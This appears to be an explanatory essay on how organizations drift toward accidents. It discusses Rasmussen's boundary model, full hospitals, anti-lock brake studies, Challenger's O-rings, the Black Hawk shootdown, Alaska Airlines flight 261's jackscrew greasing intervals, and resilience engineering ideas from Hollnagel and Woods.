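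Their main case comes from a large American hospital. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse called the recovery room to say that the patient was coming, and learned that it was full. One of the patients there should have gone straight to intensive care, which was also full. A patient in intensive care was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by a man who was ready to go home. The relative collecting him was late, and the delay held up the operating room. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks. Administrators matched each new surgical patient to another patient's expected discharge, and senior managers helped decide who got individual beds.

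In another incident, a surgical team cancelled an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic. The patient would have needed an intensive care bed afterwards, but the person due to leave that bed had got worse. The team had started before the bed was free because doing so had become routine, an example of an accepted limit gradually shifting within a single department.

Full hospitals are tightly coupled. When some beds are empty, a busy unit can keep its patients for a while without disrupting other units. In a full hospital, a small delay in one unit limits what the others can do, and the operating point starts to make large jumps. This tends to happen when the hospital is already close to its accepted limit. Staff respond in ways that help their own unit but worsen the shortage. They say a free bed is still being cleaned, exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses,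 or leave a recovered patient in intensive care to keep the place for someone else. Each of these also gives managers a less accurate idea of how close the hospital is to trouble.

The cost gradient favours a full hospital because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen connect this to the law of stretched systems, which holds that every system always operates at its capacity. They illustrate the mechanism convincingly, but with cases rather than measurements. They do not estimate how much more often patients are harmed when a hospital goes solid, and they acknowledge that few research results existed in this area.

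### Three remedies

An organization can try to stay away from the accident boundary by widening the margin, for example with better equipment. Rasmussen expected people to adapt to the extra room and use it up. Safety then depends on how the new system behaves near the boundary. Suppose the chemical plant installs a controller that quietly corrects the reactor's temperature until the controller reaches its limit. This could make the plant more dangerous, because operators may run it harder while the temperature looks steady and see no sign of trouble until it is too late to recover.

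A safety campaign creates what Rasmussen calls a counter-gradient, a pressure that opposes the pressures to reduce cost and effort. It holds the operating point back only while people maintain it, so in his view the struggle for a good safety culture never ends. Cook and Rasmussen add that a counter-gradient is especially hard to sustain when the system seems to be running well. At the chemical plant, a director who asks for more valve tests after a burst pipe will get them, but after nine years without an accident, the same request has to compete with every other use of the money.

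Rasmussen preferred a third approach: identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practise coping near them. People will adapt in any case, so it is better that they adapt to the real boundary than to a guess. Rasmussen also thought it could be safer to operate close to a known boundary than to demand a very large margin, which is likely to erode unpredictably under pressure. This approach has a practical advantage over the others because an organization that can see the boundary has less reason to maintain a larger margin than it needs.

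Rasmussen and Svedung explain the idea by comparing two weapons. A gunner must calculate a shell's path before firing and cannot correct it afterward, while a homing missile tracks its target and adjusts its course. Fixed rules are like the shell because they work only if the people who wrote them foresaw the conditions. People who can see both their objective and their current state can correct themselves as conditions change. The bridge lights that the ferry company refused would have displayed this kind of information. Management also did not answer a suggestion to install automatic gauges showing how deep the ship lay in the water.

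Boundaries must be identified before they can be made visible. Engineers can derive the conditions for safe operation of a nuclear or chemical plant from a risk analysis, but Rasmussen regarded doing so for less structured work as an open research problem. One person's boundary also depends on safeguards that other people control, so the captain could not have learned from a light showing closed doors that the ship was overloaded. People also tend to approach a boundary they can see, as nuclear operators did when they used better accident models to justify producing more power. Rasmussen counts operating closer to the boundary as a benefit, but this is true only if the boundary has been estimated correctly.

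By 2000 Rasmussen and Svedung were recommending that organizations counteract the pressures as well as identify and display the boundaries. Cook and Rasmussen observed that most safety work in healthcare tried to weaken the gradients, tighten the accepted limit or push the accident boundary further out, while hardly any tried to locate the operating point or make its movements smaller. Many people expected new information technology to push the accident boundary outward, but Cook and Rasmussen warned that creep in the accepted limit might cancel this benefit. They also warned that the technology would couple the parts of a hospital more tightly.

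### Anti-lock brakes and risk homeostasis

Rasmussen's case against wider margins depends on the claim that people use them up, which he supported with research on road traffic. Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. They worked very well on test tracks, but *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that drivers in the early tests braked from a set speed. In ordinary traffic, drivers choose their own speed and distance from the car in front.

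The best-known trial took place in Munich in the 1980s. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes, because safety-conscious people are more likely to buy cars with safety equipment and a comparison of owners can therefore mislead. They were testing psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at a level they accept. On this theory, a safety device has no lasting benefit if it leaves that accepted level unchanged. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* records the researchers' hypothesis that less cautious driving would cancel out the brakes' advantage.

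The two groups of drivers had similar overall crash rates, which is consistent with the theory, but the brakes probably still reduced the total harm. Evans (1998) points out in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the groups had different kinds of crashes, and that those the brakes apparently caused were less severe than those they prevented. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit. If crashes occur independently, each group would need about two thousand crashes for a 6% difference to be two standard errors from zero.

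Larger data sets show a benefit of about that size. Kahane and Dang's (2009) study of American crashes for the US government, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks (Automotive Fleet, 2009). The effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, because an increase in vehicles running off the road offset a decrease in collisions with pedestrians and, on wet roads, with other vehicles. The estimates were 1% fewer fatal crashes for cars and 1% more for light trucks, neither distinguishable from zero (Trailer/Body Builders, *ABS Doesn’t Reduce Fatalities, NHTSA Report Says*).

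Safety equipment can have disappointing results even when drivers don't become more reckless. Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared seven of the company's 1991 models, which lacked anti-lock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them. On wet roads, the cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance gives the driver behind less room, even if its own driver behaves as before.

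Some direct evidence suggests that drivers change how they drive. Researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front more closely, though they were no faster, possibly because the traffic was dense. The study did not assign drivers at random, but the result is consistent with adaptation. The researchers concluded that drivers compensate more for anti-lock brakes, which help to prevent a crash, than for airbags, which only soften one.

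This difference fits Rasmussen's account better than Wilde's. Rasmussen accepted that people often compensate but doubted that they regulate an abstract quantity called risk. In his view they respond to how the car handles near the point where they would lose control, which better brakes change and an airbag does not. Wilde's theory is also difficult to refute, because nobody can observe the level of risk that a driver accepts. If crashes fall after a new device is introduced, a defender can say that the accepted level must have fallen too. The strict form of the theory, in which compensation is complete, is hard to reconcile with a lasting fall of 6 to 8% in crashes. It is even harder to reconcile with the record of electronic stability control, a later system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid and seems to have reduced nearly every type of accident.

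The brake studies therefore support a weaker claim than Rasmussen needed. People use up part of some added margins, and how much they use depends on the device. Organizations may behave differently from drivers. A taxi driver can feel the car grip the road, but the directors of a ferry company cannot sense how many of its safeguards still work, and by Rasmussen's own argument defence in depth hides this from them. If directors use up a margin, they do so because they have inferred from a calculation or a long quiet period that it is there. An engineer who proposes a second relief valve for the chemical plant should expect people to use up some of its safety benefit, but has no good reason to expect them to use up all of it.

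## Normalization of deviance, practical drift and drift into failure

Rasmussen's model explains why an organization's safety margin tends to shrink, but not what the people inside notice as this happens. Three other writers each addressed that question through a single accident. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because no disaster follows. Scott Snook, a military engineer turned organizational theorist, studied a friendly-fire shootdown over Iraq and described practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Sidney Dekker used the crash of an Alaska Airlines jet to illustrate drift into failure, in which many small decisions gradually move a whole operation toward the accident boundary.

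The three concepts differ in what moves, why it moves and who could have seen it, and these differences affect prevention. For example, an auditor who compares practice with procedure can catch practical drift but will find nothing wrong if the procedure itself has moved. People often use the three terms as synonyms, however. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online introduction to the subject, presents *Challenger* and the Iraq shootdown as examples of one general phenomenon. It also explains that in all three concepts, nobody plans the outcome. This distinguishes drift from the political tactic of splitting an unpopular change into steps too small for opponents to notice.

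### O-ring damage on the space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Its two solid-fuel booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. It was 36 °F at launch, cold enough to stiffen the rubber, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints.

The designers intended that hot gas would never damage the rings. In 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight, tests showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, the opposite of what the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected. Two engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center urged a redesign, without success. An eroded ring was found after the second flight, in 1981, and the rings suffered damage on 14 of the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last one. According to the Rogers Commission's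 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, reconstructs how people came to accept damage to the rings that sealed the shuttle's booster joints. After a flight with damaged rings, engineers acknowledged a possible danger, investigated it, and found technical reasons to expect the joint to work next time. Managers formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle came back safely. The accepted damage then became the baseline for judging the next case. Erosion surprised engineers at first, but they later regarded it as acceptable if it stayed within the range they had already seen and tests showed that a ring could survive it. In April 1985 gas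 burned through a primary ring and reached the backup, and the flights continued. Cook and Rasmussen's accepted limit moves outward in the same way, but Vaughan's account adds that analyses, meetings and signatures supported every step.

Safe flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four safe flights hardly distinguish between these figures. If the true chance was 1 in 100, all 24 flights would succeed about 79% of the time. Even if it was 1 in 25, they would all succeed about 38% of the time. The damaged rings were far more informative because they appeared on more than half the flights, but NASA took their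 survival as reassurance.

### The safety factor of three

Before *Challenger*'s last flight, officials considered the O-ring erosion on a flight a year earlier, which had reached a depth of one third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so they claimed a safety factor of three.

Feynman objected that a safety factor compares a part's strength with the load it was designed to bear, and nobody had designed the rings to erode. If engineers build a bridge for a certain load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through when that load first crosses, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even though it is still standing. Its design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked at all under that load.

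Nobody understood what caused the erosion either, or why it varied between flights and between joints, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight. In terms of the β formula, officials compared an observed load with a capacity but knew almost nothing about the spread of the load.

NASA modeled the depth of erosion as proportional to the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring, an exponent obtained by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half. With that much scatter, a predicted depth of one third of the radius could actually be two thirds, which would cut the claimed safety factor from 3 to 1.5. The strength of the gas jet was also unpredictable, because it depended on holes that formed in the joint's protective putty. Gas sometimes blew past a ring that had eroded only partly or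 not at all, so the depth of erosion was not a reliable measure of how close a joint was to failing.

Feynman found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines, which worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight. Originally, it seems, engineers could certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. NASA later applied the rule to separate components. When turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit for all such blades, abandoning the factor of two. Defenders of the limit pointed out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, and half of that, 1,900 seconds, was above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, NASA stopped counting cracks as failures and counted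 only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had failed.

Feynman conceded that the last change might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Investigators usually look for loosened standards only in whatever caused the accident. The engines are useful evidence because Feynman found loosened standards there even though the engines had not failed, although he was still examining an organization that had just lost a shuttle.

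### Vaughan's case against the amoral calculator

A simpler explanation is that managers understood the danger and launched anyway to keep to the schedule. Vaughan calls this the amoral calculator model. According to *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the model holds that competition for scarce resources leads people to break rules on their organization's behalf, and that these violations look intentional because the rules carry penalties. Vaughan at first believed something similar about NASA. In 2025 she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the commission's report had seemed to show "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind".

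Vaughan then checked the three most controversial apparent violations and found them "completely in accordance with NASA rules", as quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. For example, managers had approved waivers that let the shuttle fly although the joints did not meet a requirement for a dependable backup. Members of the commission thought managers had recklessly dismissed the requirement, but a waiver at NASA was a formal procedure.

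This finding undermines the argument that the managers broke rules and so must have had bad intentions, since Vaughan's evidence suggests they did not break the rules in question. Schedules could still have mattered. In her book's chapter on the "culture of production", Vaughan argues that NASA's staff had come to see cost and schedule as ordinary parts of engineering work. Such pressure can influence a decision without anyone consciously trading lives for time.

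Feynman's and Vaughan's remarks about Russian roulette are compatible, though they seem to conflict. Feynman wrote that surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next, criticizing the inference from past success to future safety. Vaughan wrote that nobody at NASA was playing the game, describing what people there believed. Engineers can make the inference Feynman criticized without recognizing the danger.

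Vaughan also explains why senior officials did not correct the mistake. She uses the term structural secrecy for the way an organization's structure keeps information from people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. Specialists know their own component, and each level of management condenses its findings for the level above, so years of worry about a joint may reach the top as one line on a list of acceptable risks. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the recent history of the O-rings, Thiokol's initial written advice against launching below 53 °F, or its engineers' continued objections after their managers reversed that advice. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

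The commission blamed individuals more than Vaughan did. It concluded, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials. Vaughan replied that the managers had followed the reporting rules, which did not require them to pass on a problem they considered resolved at their own level. This defence is weakest for the evening before the launch, when the disagreement was fresh and serious and a manager could have reported it whether or not the rules required it.

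That evening the engineers also faced a reversed burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that this time they had to prove the boosters were not ready. They knew of severe erosion on a launch at 53 °F, and their tests showed that cold rubber was slow to spring back into shape. But gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75 °F, so they could not prove that temperature was to blame. In 1981 an eroded ring was itself a reason for concern, but by 1986 flying with eroded rings was normal, and anyone who wanted to stop a launch needed evidence of some further danger.

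### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Controllers in an AWACS, an American radar aircraft, were responsible for tracking both the fighters and the helicopters.

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook traced the 1994 shootdown of two US Black Hawk helicopters by US fighters over northern Iraq partly to habits that had developed during three years of patrols. Written orders required fighters to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopters routinely went in first. Inside the zone, the helicopters also failed to change radio frequency as they were supposed to, and they kept transmitting the identification code for flights outside it. Snook calls this kind of change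 practical drift, which he defines as "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure" (quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*).

Snook's theory sorts situations by how closely units depend on one another and by whether people follow the common rules or the demands of their own task. The four combinations form a cycle:

1. **Designed.** Planners imagine the most dangerous situation, in which every unit depends on the others, and write detailed rules to coordinate them.
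2. **Engineered.** The organization begins work under these rules. On most days the units hardly affect one another, so many of the rules seem unnecessary.
3. **Applied.** Each unit replaces the awkward rules with habits that suit its own work. Practical drift is the movement from the second stage to this one, and it can continue for years because the new habits work.
4. **Failed.** An unusual event makes the units depend on one another again. Each follows its own habits but expects the others to follow the written rules.

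After an accident, the organization usually returns to the first stage and writes stricter rules. These fit everyday work even less well, so people have more reason to drift from them.

Local habits fail in the fourth stage because people use a common rule both to decide what to do and to predict what others will do. A unit that adapts the rule may do its own job better but become less predictable to other units. For example, traffic flows well in a remote village where everyone drives on the wrong side of the road, until a visitor arrives who expects them to follow the usual rule.

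These changes can also look small from within each unit. Suppose that five units share ten rules, and each has abandoned a different one. An auditor who visits any one unit will find it following 90% of the rules. But when all five units have to work together, only five of the ten rules are still followed by everyone.

The F-15 pilots were in a similar position. They had little reason to expect friendly helicopters because, under the written orders, they should have been the first aircraft in the zone that day. The helicopters did not transmit the code for the zone, and their crews were not listening on the fighters' frequency. The search, the code and the radio all relied on the Army and the Air Force following the same rules, so they were not the three independent safeguards they appeared to be. A separate electronic identification system also gave the pilots no clear result, so they had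 to identify the helicopters by sight.

Practical drift should be the easiest of the three to detect, because investigators can compare what people do with a written document. In Iraq, the helicopter crews knew their own habits, and AWACS controllers had watched them fly this way many times. But nobody compared the habits of all the units with the orders and asked what would happen if the units met unexpectedly. Researchers could test the prediction from Snook's theory that such accidents should cluster when separate units suddenly become dependent on one another. One shootdown illustrates the prediction but can't confirm it.

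### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. In aircraft of this type, pilots adjust the angle of the horizontal tail with a jackscrew, a long steel screw that a motor turns inside a softer bronze nut. The nut's threads carry the load and wear away with use, and grease slows the wear. The threads of a new nut can carry more than 15 times the maximum design load. The threads on flight 261 had lost about 90% of their thickness before the rest sheared off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found no effective grease where the screw and nut met.

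Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* presents the crash as an example of drift into failure, which he considers the greatest remaining risk in industries that are already safe. In his account, ordinary staff doing ordinary work have to reconcile safety with staying in business, and they move toward danger in small steps. Like Rasmussen, he stresses that savings show up sooner than risks, though he puts more weight on the role of the protective structure. Committees, manufacturers and regulators exist to keep aircraft away from the accident boundary, but in this case they helped to move the operation toward it.

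Dekker's main evidence is the growing interval, in flight hours, between greasings of the jackscrew. The table follows the records the Board's investigators compiled.

| Date | Interval (flight hours) | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 300–350 | Original standard of Douglas, the manufacturer, for the earlier DC-9 |
| Later | 600–900 | Douglas's first maintenance planning documents |
| March 1985 | 700 | Alaska's first approved programme for the MD-80 series |
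| March 1987 | 500 | Alaska greases at every "B check", a routine inspection |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | Alaska abolishes B checks and greases at every eighth "A check" |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | A checks move from every 125 hours to every 150 |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | A checks move to every 200 hours |
| July 1996 | About 2,550 | Alaska greases every eight months, with no limit on hours |

The interval grew less steadily than Dekker suggests. He reports a rise to 1,000 hours in 1987, but according to the records, Alaska shortened the interval that year from 700 hours to 500. Alaska also never used the original interval of 300 to 350 hours. Its interval grew about fivefold, from 500 hours in 1987 to 2,550 in 1996.

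Some of the increases resulted from decisions that were not about the jackscrew. In 1994 the airline added 50 hours to the interval between A checks. Because it greased the jackscrew at every eighth check, this added 400 hours to the greasing interval. A manager could have examined the 50-hour change carefully without thinking about the jackscrew.

The approvals offered little protection. The Board concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved the extensions, but the Board's investigators could not determine what evidence, if any, the airline had offered for those of 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1996 the FAA's inspector accepted the eight-month interval because the manufacturer by then recommended greasing every 3,600 hours. That recommendation came from an industry group that had lengthened the intervals for a whole package of tasks without analysing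 each one. The group had not considered the earlier figure of 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change. The airline and the inspector both relied on the recommendation, but nobody involved in making it had checked whether the jackscrew could go that long without grease.

Outsiders could have noticed that Alaska's lubrication interval was unusual. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that some other carriers greased the jackscrew every 500 hours. But Alaska would have looked cautious compared with the manufacturer's latest advice.

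### The check that could have found the wear

Mechanics measured wear in the nut by testing how far it could move against the screw. Alaska did this every 5,000 flight hours in 1985, about every 6,400 in 1988 and about every 9,550 from 1996. (The airline's approved programme required the measurement only at every second "C check". Dekker starts this series at 2,500 hours, which was the interval between C checks.) The manufacturer recommended a measurement every 30 months or about 7,000 hours, whichever came first. Alaska adopted the 30-month limit but not the limit on hours.

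An interval set in months also covers more flight hours when an airline flies its aircraft more. Alaska's aircraft flew about 246 hours a month in 1988 and about 318 in 1996. Even if the airline had kept its 1988 interval of 26 months, the flight time between measurements would have risen from 6,400 hours to about 8,300.

The last measurement on the accident aircraft, in September 1997, first gave 0.040 inch, the limit for replacing the nut. A mechanic planned a replacement, but three days later a repeat check gave 0.033 inch and the airline returned the aircraft to service. The next measurement was due in March 2000, a month or two after the crash.

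At the expected wear rate of 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, this was no reason for alarm, because the nut would have taken 60,000 hours to reach about 0.093 inch, where the threads begin to give way. But the nut actually wore at an average of about 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours. If that rate were constant, it would have reached 0.093 inch in 5,000 hours, well before the next measurement. The long interval between measurements was therefore safe only if mechanics had greased the screw properly.

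They had not always done so. The mechanic responsible for the last greasing said the job took about an hour, but the manufacturer estimated about four and a half hours. Dekker claims that in the drift before this accident "no rules were violated". This is true of the interval extensions at most. The airline measured wear with a home-made tool that did not match the manufacturer's drawing, and it changed its brand of grease without the approvals that its own procedures required. Tests later ruled out the grease as a cause, and the investigators could not tell whether the tool had affected the last measurement. They concluded that the airline's maintenance programme had widespread deficiencies.

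Flight 261 therefore combined two of the three processes. The official greasing interval lengthened, as in drift into failure, while the work on the aircraft fell short of the written procedure, as in practical drift. Only three of the airline's 34 aircraft of this type had nuts known to have worn unusually fast, so a proper greasing evidently lasted the full eight months. The longer interval was harmful because it left less margin for poor maintenance. One missed greasing meant 1,000 hours between greasings under the 1987 schedule, but about 5,100 under the 1996 schedule.

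Dekker thinks incident reports can do little to make very safe industries safer. Mechanics often greased the jackscrew at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through panels with hardly enough room for a hand. They did not report this because it was how the job always went. Dekker infers that accidents in such industries are preceded by normal work rather than by incidents.

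The jackscrew's history does not support so general a claim. In 1984 the manufacturer told operators about three badly worn assemblies and blamed poor lubrication. In 1991 it reported another case of rapid wear and repeated its advice to grease every 600 hours. These incidents happened at other airlines, but Alaska's maintenance department received the 1991 letter. The reporting was also incomplete. Airlines were not required to record their wear measurements, so a steady worsening could pass unnoticed, a problem that better records would have addressed.

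### A case in which nobody breaks a rule

The three concepts compare as follows.

| | Normalization of deviance | Practical drift | Drift into failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | A group's judgement of which anomalies are acceptable | Local practice, while the written rule stays the same | The operation as a whole, including its official limits |
| Why it moves | Anomalies end without disaster, and analysis seems to explain them | The rule does not suit everyday work | Scarcity and competition influence many small decisions |
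| Who could see it | People who know about the anomalies and remember the original standard | Anyone who compares practice with procedure in every unit | Someone who compares current limits with the assumptions behind the design |

These concepts are hardest to tell apart when everyone has followed the rules. A hypothetical airline extends its greasing interval from 500 hours to 2,550 in small steps, each with the regulator's approval. Its mechanics follow every instruction exactly, and for years every nut wears at the expected rate. Then an undetectable defect in the grease causes two successive greasings of one jackscrew to fail. The nut starts with 0.033 inch of wear and wears at 0.012 inch per 1,000 hours until the next good greasing. Under the old interval, it would have gone about 1,000 hours without effective grease and reached 0.045 inch of wear, well short of the 0.093 inch at which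 the threads begin to give way. Under the new interval, it goes 5,100 hours and reaches 0.094 inch, and the aircraft crashes.

Practical drift does not apply, since the mechanics did exactly what the written procedure required. Normalization of deviance comes closer but does not fit either. In Vaughan's account, people see an anomaly, such as an eroded ring, and persuade themselves that it is acceptable. At this airline every nut wore as expected, so there was no anomaly to explain away, although 2,550 hours could be seen as a departure from an older standard that had come to seem normal. The concept would apply if mechanics had found rapid wear and managers had responded by raising the wear limit. Following the rules would not exclude it, because Vaughan found that NASA had followed its rules too.

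Of the three concepts, only drift into failure still applies. The official greasing interval grew in small steps, each of which saved money, and the aircraft became less able to survive a failed greasing. Before the crash, an engineer could have calculated this loss of margin from the wear rate of an ungreased nut.

The concept covers this case partly because its criteria are so easy to meet. Many successful improvements also consist of small, approved, money-saving steps. Suppose a second airline made the same changes after switching to a grease that lasts five times as long. Even when a batch of this grease is defective, the nut wears only a fifth as fast. Two failed greasings would then add about 0.012 inch of wear, the same as under the old interval, so the airline's margin against them would not have shrunk. Someone who saw only the two airlines' approved intervals could not tell which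 airline had drifted.

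## Adaptive capacity and the difference between adaptation and drift

The two hypothetical airlines lengthened their greasing intervals by the same steps, but only one of them lost any margin. Departures from a plan can be just as hard to judge. Helicopter crews in Iraq followed their own habits, with fatal results. But nurses and plant operators depart from written plans every day, and often prevent accidents by doing so. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety science that took shape in the mid-2000s, studies how they do it. Its central concept is adaptive capacity, the ability of a system to change how it works when events go beyond what its designers prepared it for.

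### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, distinguishes work-as-imagined, the work that managers and rule writers expect, from work-as-done, what people actually do. Suppose the chemical plant's procedure for restarting the reactor assumes two working pumps. On a night when one is out for repair, an experienced operator heats the reactor more slowly than the procedure requires so the remaining pump can keep up. Breaking the rule in this case makes the plant safer. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators made the accident worse by following their training.

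Plans often assume conditions that do not hold. *Safer Healthcare* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016) reports a study in which four clinical systems in British hospitals worked as intended on only 81 to 87% of occasions. The figures imply that doctors lack clinical information at about 3 in 20 outpatient appointments, and that equipment is missing or faulty in one operation in seven. Staff who face such problems every week have to improvise. So a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is not in itself evidence of drift, because practice may never have matched the procedure.

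Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off helps explain the gap. People rarely have time to be as thorough as a task ideally requires, so they save effort where they expect it to be safe, for example by assuming a colleague will check the same thing later. They are usually right. But suppose two people check each delivery of chemicals, and each misses 5% of mistakes when working thoroughly. If they work independently, about 0.25% of mistakes get past both. If each relies on the other and misses 30%, then 9% get past both, compared with the 5% that one thorough person working alone would miss.

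The same shortcuts come before both successes and accidents, so Hollnagel wants researchers to study ordinary successful work as well as failures, an approach he calls Safety-II. He devised the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to map how everyday variations combine. But people who study success can mistake luck for skill, as NASA did with its safe shuttle flights.

Hollnagel also lists four abilities that a resilient organization needs: to respond to events, to monitor its own condition and surroundings, to anticipate future events, and to learn from experience. The company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* was weak at monitoring the ship's doors, at anticipating the effect of having one fewer deck officer, and at learning from earlier sailings with open doors. An assessor can use the list to decide what to examine, but not to judge how much of each ability is enough.

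### Brittleness and graceful extensibility

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, has developed the most detailed account of adaptive capacity. In 2006 he described four of its properties. Buffering capacity is the size and kind of disruption that a system can absorb without breaking down. Flexibility is its ability to reorganize itself when conditions change. Margin is how close it is operating to a limit. Tolerance is whether it gets worse gradually or collapses near that limit.

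Tolerance describes how a system behaves when it is overloaded, which β, the number of standard deviations between average operation and failure, does not measure. Suppose that two cooling systems each exceed their capacity on one day in a thousand. When the first is overloaded, the reactor warms slowly and the operators have an hour to act. When the second is overloaded, it trips a fuse and stops completely, so it is much more dangerous even though it has the same β.

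Woods calls a system like the second one brittle. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines brittleness as a rapid fall in performance when events push a system past what it can handle. Its opposite, graceful extensibility, is the ability to extend what the system can handle at that point by bringing in new resources, priorities and ways of working together. An emergency department that treats minor injuries in the lobby after a train crash has some of this ability. Woods (2018) also counts people who keep to a plan as adapting, provided they can still reassess whether it fits the situation.

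The quantity Woods most wants organizations to track is the risk of saturation. A system is saturated when current demands have used up all its ways of responding. To judge the risk, managers compare the capacity that remains with what they will need for present and coming events. Simple queueing theory shows why this matters. If patients arrive at random and consultations vary randomly in length, the average time a patient spends at a clinic with one doctor is:

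average time = 1 / (patients the doctor can see per hour − patients arriving per hour)

If a doctor can see 10 patients an hour and 8 arrive, patients spend an average of 30 minutes waiting and being seen. At 9 arrivals an hour the average is one hour, and at 9.5 it is two hours. Going from 9 to 9.5 arrivals adds twice as much time as going from 8 to 9.

Better equipment might let the doctor see 12 patients an hour, which would cut the two-hour average to 24 minutes. According to the law of stretched systems, this relief will not last, because people will use any improvement to do more work or to work faster. If the manager responds by booking 11.5 patients an hour, the average returns to two hours. The clinic then treats more patients but is as close to saturation as before. Experience with anti-lock brakes suggests the law is too strong if it means people always use up the whole improvement.

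In *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods pairs the law of stretched systems with the law of fluency, which holds that people who adapt well make difficult work look easy. Managers who see a calm control room may conclude that it has staff to spare, remove the people who were keeping it calm, and not learn what those people did until the next emergency.

Most of the evidence for graceful extensibility comes from case studies. In 2018 Woods derived ten general propositions about it from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. These assumptions are hard to dispute, but they do not show how much graceful extensibility a particular hospital or plant has. If researchers infer from a collapse that a system lacked it, they cannot then use that lack to explain the collapse. To explain it that way, they would need to measure the system's remaining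 capacity beforehand.

### Two ideas of a boundary

Woods and Rasmussen mean different things by "boundary". Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* compares Woods's version to an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes at which it can fly safely. Crossing any edge of the envelope, by flying too slowly, too fast or too high, can cause an accident, whereas only one of the three boundaries in Rasmussen's model is directly about accidents. Woods also treats a boundary as a zone in which the system changes from one way of working to another, and people can sometimes extend the boundary as they approach it.

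The two also differ on what production pressure does. Rasmussen argues that it moves the operating point toward the accident boundary, and Woods adds that it makes the system more brittle once it gets there. At the chemical plant, removing the second night operator may not change the reactor's temperature, so a manager watching the temperature would see no migration. But the plant now has one person to deal with an emergency that used to occupy two. The two accounts are compatible, but an organization that uses only Rasmussen's could miss this kind of loss.

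In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods*, Woods points out that a system's limits also move when nobody inside it does anything. A plant that has not changed in ten years may be closer to its limits because the river that cools it has become warmer.

### How adaptation fails

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three patterns, which they illustrate with firefighting and crisis management.

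One is decompensation, in which a system runs out of ways to respond while the problem keeps growing. For example, the controller that corrects the chemical plant's reactor temperature might open a cooling valve a further 2 percentage points each week as a pipe fouls. If the valve starts at 60% open, it reaches its limit after 20 weeks. The temperature would barely change until then, so only an operator who watched the valve would have months of warning. Woods regards skill at anticipation as the main protection against this failure.

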